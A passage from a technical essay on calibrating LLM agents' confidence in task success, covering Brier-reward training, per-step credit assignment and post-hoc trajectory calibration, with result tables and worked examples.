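1. The agent attempts each of four tasks six times. At every step, it chooses an action and states the chance that the attempt will eventually succeed.
2. When an attempt ends, the training program labels every step in it with the final result.
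3. The program scores each stated confidence as 1 − (c − Y)². A confidence of 80% scores 0.96 at any step of a successful attempt and 0.36 at any step of a failed one.
4. It compares each score with the average for the same task, and each attempt's result with that task's success rate.
5. It makes the responses that did better than average more likely, then repeats the process with new tasks, 120 times in all.

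A control version of the agent received a reward for stating its confidence in the right format but not for calibration. The other versions also received a small bonus, either for keeping their confidence away from 0% and 100% or for varying it between steps. The table shows two of the four calibrated versions.

| Version | Average confidence, first three steps | ECE, first three steps | Average confidence, all steps | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps |
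|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48% | 0.28 | 48% | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Format reward only | 48% | 0.29 | 47% | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| Brier reward, bonus for avoiding extremes | 19% | 0.05 | 16% | 0.12 | 0.76 |
| Brier reward, bonus for variety | 11% | 0.12 | 9% | 0.05 | 0.79 |

Successful attempts accounted for about 20% of the first three steps but only about 5% of all steps.

Most of the improvement in calibration came from the agent learning how rarely it succeeds, as Hathidara acknowledges. In the first three steps, always predicting a 20% chance of success would give a Brier score of 0.16. The untrained agent scored 0.23, and the four calibrated versions scored between 0.14 and 0.16.

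The first bonus also kept the agent from becoming fully calibrated. With that bonus, the average reward is highest at a confidence of (p + 0.2)/1.4, where p is the chance of success. An agent with a 5% chance of success therefore does best by reporting 18% confidence, close to the 16% that this version averaged. Much of its remaining overconfidence may come from the reward.

Neither version in the table was well calibrated both early on and over all steps. Each version's average confidence was almost the same early on as over all steps, although the share of steps from successful attempts was only a quarter as large over all steps. Economists' stated uncertainty also changed too little with the horizon. Over all steps, how long an attempt had lasted predicted failure better than the agent's confidence did, both before and after training.

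Training improved discrimination at the start. Among the 10% of early steps where the agent was most confident, the success rate rose from 49% to 56–66%. At the first step, before the agent had seen the effect of any action, AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.64–0.70. But the agent got no better at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task. It had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner, which would help a supervisor decide which tasks to delegate but not which attempts to stop.

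The household results come from one training run per version, so some of the differences between versions may be due to chance. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, AUROC over all steps rose less, from 0.70 to 0.73, and the increase was not statistically significant.

### Credit for single steps

Hathidara's method gives separate feedback on confidence at each step, but gives every action in an attempt the same feedback. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. If two of six attempts succeed, the average result is 0.33. Every action in a successful attempt, including wasted moves, then gets a credit of +0.67, and every action in a failed attempt, including good moves, gets −0.33.

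The confidence reward varies from step to step. If the average confidence score for the task is 0.75, a step in a failed attempt gets −0.39 for stating 80% and +0.21 for stating 20%. The agent can learn from this that it was too confident at a particular step, but not which action caused the failure.

Assigning credit to individual actions requires an estimate of what would have happened next. One approach trains a second model, called a critic, to predict the final result from each step, much as in temporal-difference learning. If the estimated chance of success falls from 60% to 30% after an action, the action gets a credit of −0.3. Another approach compares attempts that reached the same situation but differed in the action that followed.

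When the only reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the critic and an agent's self-assessment both estimate the probability of success. But the critic does not need to be calibrated to assign credit well. If its estimate fell from 90% to 60% after an action, the action would receive −0.3 even if both estimates were 30 points too high. An agent could therefore learn better actions while its estimates of success stayed overconfident until the end.

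Hathidara compared three methods of assigning credit, using recordings of a simulated shopping task. In two training runs each, GRPO reached AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.68, and a version that compares each response with the average of the others reached 0.80 and 0.88. Training with a critic failed because the model never learned to state its confidence in the required format. The results show that the choice of method can matter, but the test data contained only about 20 successful steps, and the comparison measured discrimination rather than calibration.

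These experiments do not show that better credit for single steps improves both calibration and success. On the household tasks, calibration improved but the success rate stayed at about 20%. When Hathidara repeated the training on a text adventure game, the success rate rose from 15% to 26%. The published results for the game cover discrimination but not calibration, and the effect of the confidence reward could not be separated from that of learning the format. Even after training, early confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same task (AUROC 0.51).

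Other recent methods train agents' confidence in reasoning and tool use. According to Hathidara, these methods evaluate that confidence by whether the current answer or step is correct, not by whether the whole task eventually succeeds.

### Correcting confidence from the whole run

A developer can also leave the agent unchanged and correct its confidence afterwards. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) describes one such method, Holistic Trajectory Calibration, which needs access to the probabilities that a language model gives to the words, or parts of words, it produces.

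The researchers record these probabilities throughout a run and reduce the record to 48 numbers. These describe how the probabilities change between steps, how much they vary within a step, what they look like in the first and last steps, and how long the run is. The researchers then fit a formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability of success. One version drops most of the 48 numbers to reduce the risk of fitting chance patterns in a small sample.

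The method adjusts agents' confidence and works fairly well when few outcomes are available. With 100 to 400 runs of SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, it was more accurate and more stable than larger neural networks. The table compares the reduced version with agents' own stated confidence. GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

| Question set | ECE, stated | ECE, corrected | AUROC, stated | AUROC, corrected |
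|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPQA | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The largest gain was on Humanity's Last Exam, where the correction reduced the Brier score from 0.53 to 0.09. This gain probably required little information about individual runs. The published scores are consistent with a success rate of about 10%, and an agent with that rate would also score 0.09 by predicting 10% every time. On the other two sets, the clear rise in AUROC shows that the record helped to separate successes from failures.

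Zhang and colleagues also compared their method with temperature scaling, a standard correction that makes confidence less extreme. Temperature scaling left an ECE of about 0.44 on Humanity's Last Exam. In its usual form, it can lower a high estimate towards 50% but never below it, so it can't correct an agent that is confident and nearly always wrong. A simple correction that could learn the base rate would have been a stronger baseline.

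The weights offer some clues about causes, since measures from the first or last step were most often the strongest predictors of failure. But an uncertain final step may be a symptom of an earlier mistake, so the weights do not solve the credit-assignment problem. Because the method uses the complete run, its estimate could be used to decide whether to restart, but not whether to stop a run early. Zhang and colleagues suggest applying the method to unfinished runs as well.

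Some of the success labels may be wrong too. An AI judge decided whether answers were correct, and it agreed with human experts in 90% to 95% of the cases they checked. If 10% of answers are right, and the judge mislabels 5% of the right answers and 5% of the wrong ones, the measured success rate will be 14%, and a calibrator would learn that figure rather than 10%.

### From short tasks to long ones

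Neither Hathidara nor Zhang and colleagues trained on short tasks and then tested calibration on longer tasks of the same kind. Hathidara trained a separate agent for each environment. But Zhang and colleagues moved their calibrator between question sets, which gives some indirect evidence. The table compares the reduced versions of a calibrator fitted elsewhere and one fitted on the target set. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

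| Fitted on | Tested on | ECE, fitted elsewhere | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC, fitted elsewhere | AUROC, fitted on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |

The result in the first row is the most encouraging for longer tasks, because HotpotQA requires an agent to combine several facts. But the two sets are similar in other ways, and the researchers did not isolate the effect of length.

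In the last row, the calibrator from MMLU-Pro ranked runs as well as one fitted on the exam itself, but its estimates were about 50 percentage points too high, probably because agents succeed far less often on the exam than on MMLU-Pro.

Moving to longer tasks could cause the same failure. The agent in the earlier example completes 84% of ten-step tasks but 50% of 40-step ones. If a calibrator trained on the ten-step tasks kept predicting 84% for the 40-step ones, it would be overconfident by 34 percentage points.

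Developers could correct the average error with fairly few results from long tasks. If about half the tasks succeed, 25 independent results give the success rate with a standard error of ten percentage points, and 100 results reduce it to five. Developers would need many more results to learn which long tasks will succeed.

Fitting the calibrator on varied tasks may also help. Zhang and colleagues fitted one on seven combined question sets and tested it on GAIA, a set of tasks that require planning and tools. Its ECE was 0.118, compared with 0.142 for a calibrator fitted on GAIA. But the calibrator fitted on GAIA had a better Brier score (0.233 against 0.245) and AUROC (0.686 against 0.647), so fitting on the target tasks was still useful.

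In a direct test, researchers could train an agent's confidence only on chains of up to ten arithmetic steps, then measure it on chains of 20, 40 and 80. They would need to separate the effect of length from that of a lower success rate, as in the experiment proposed earlier. They should also report calibration at the first step separately, because the horizon shrinks as the agent works.
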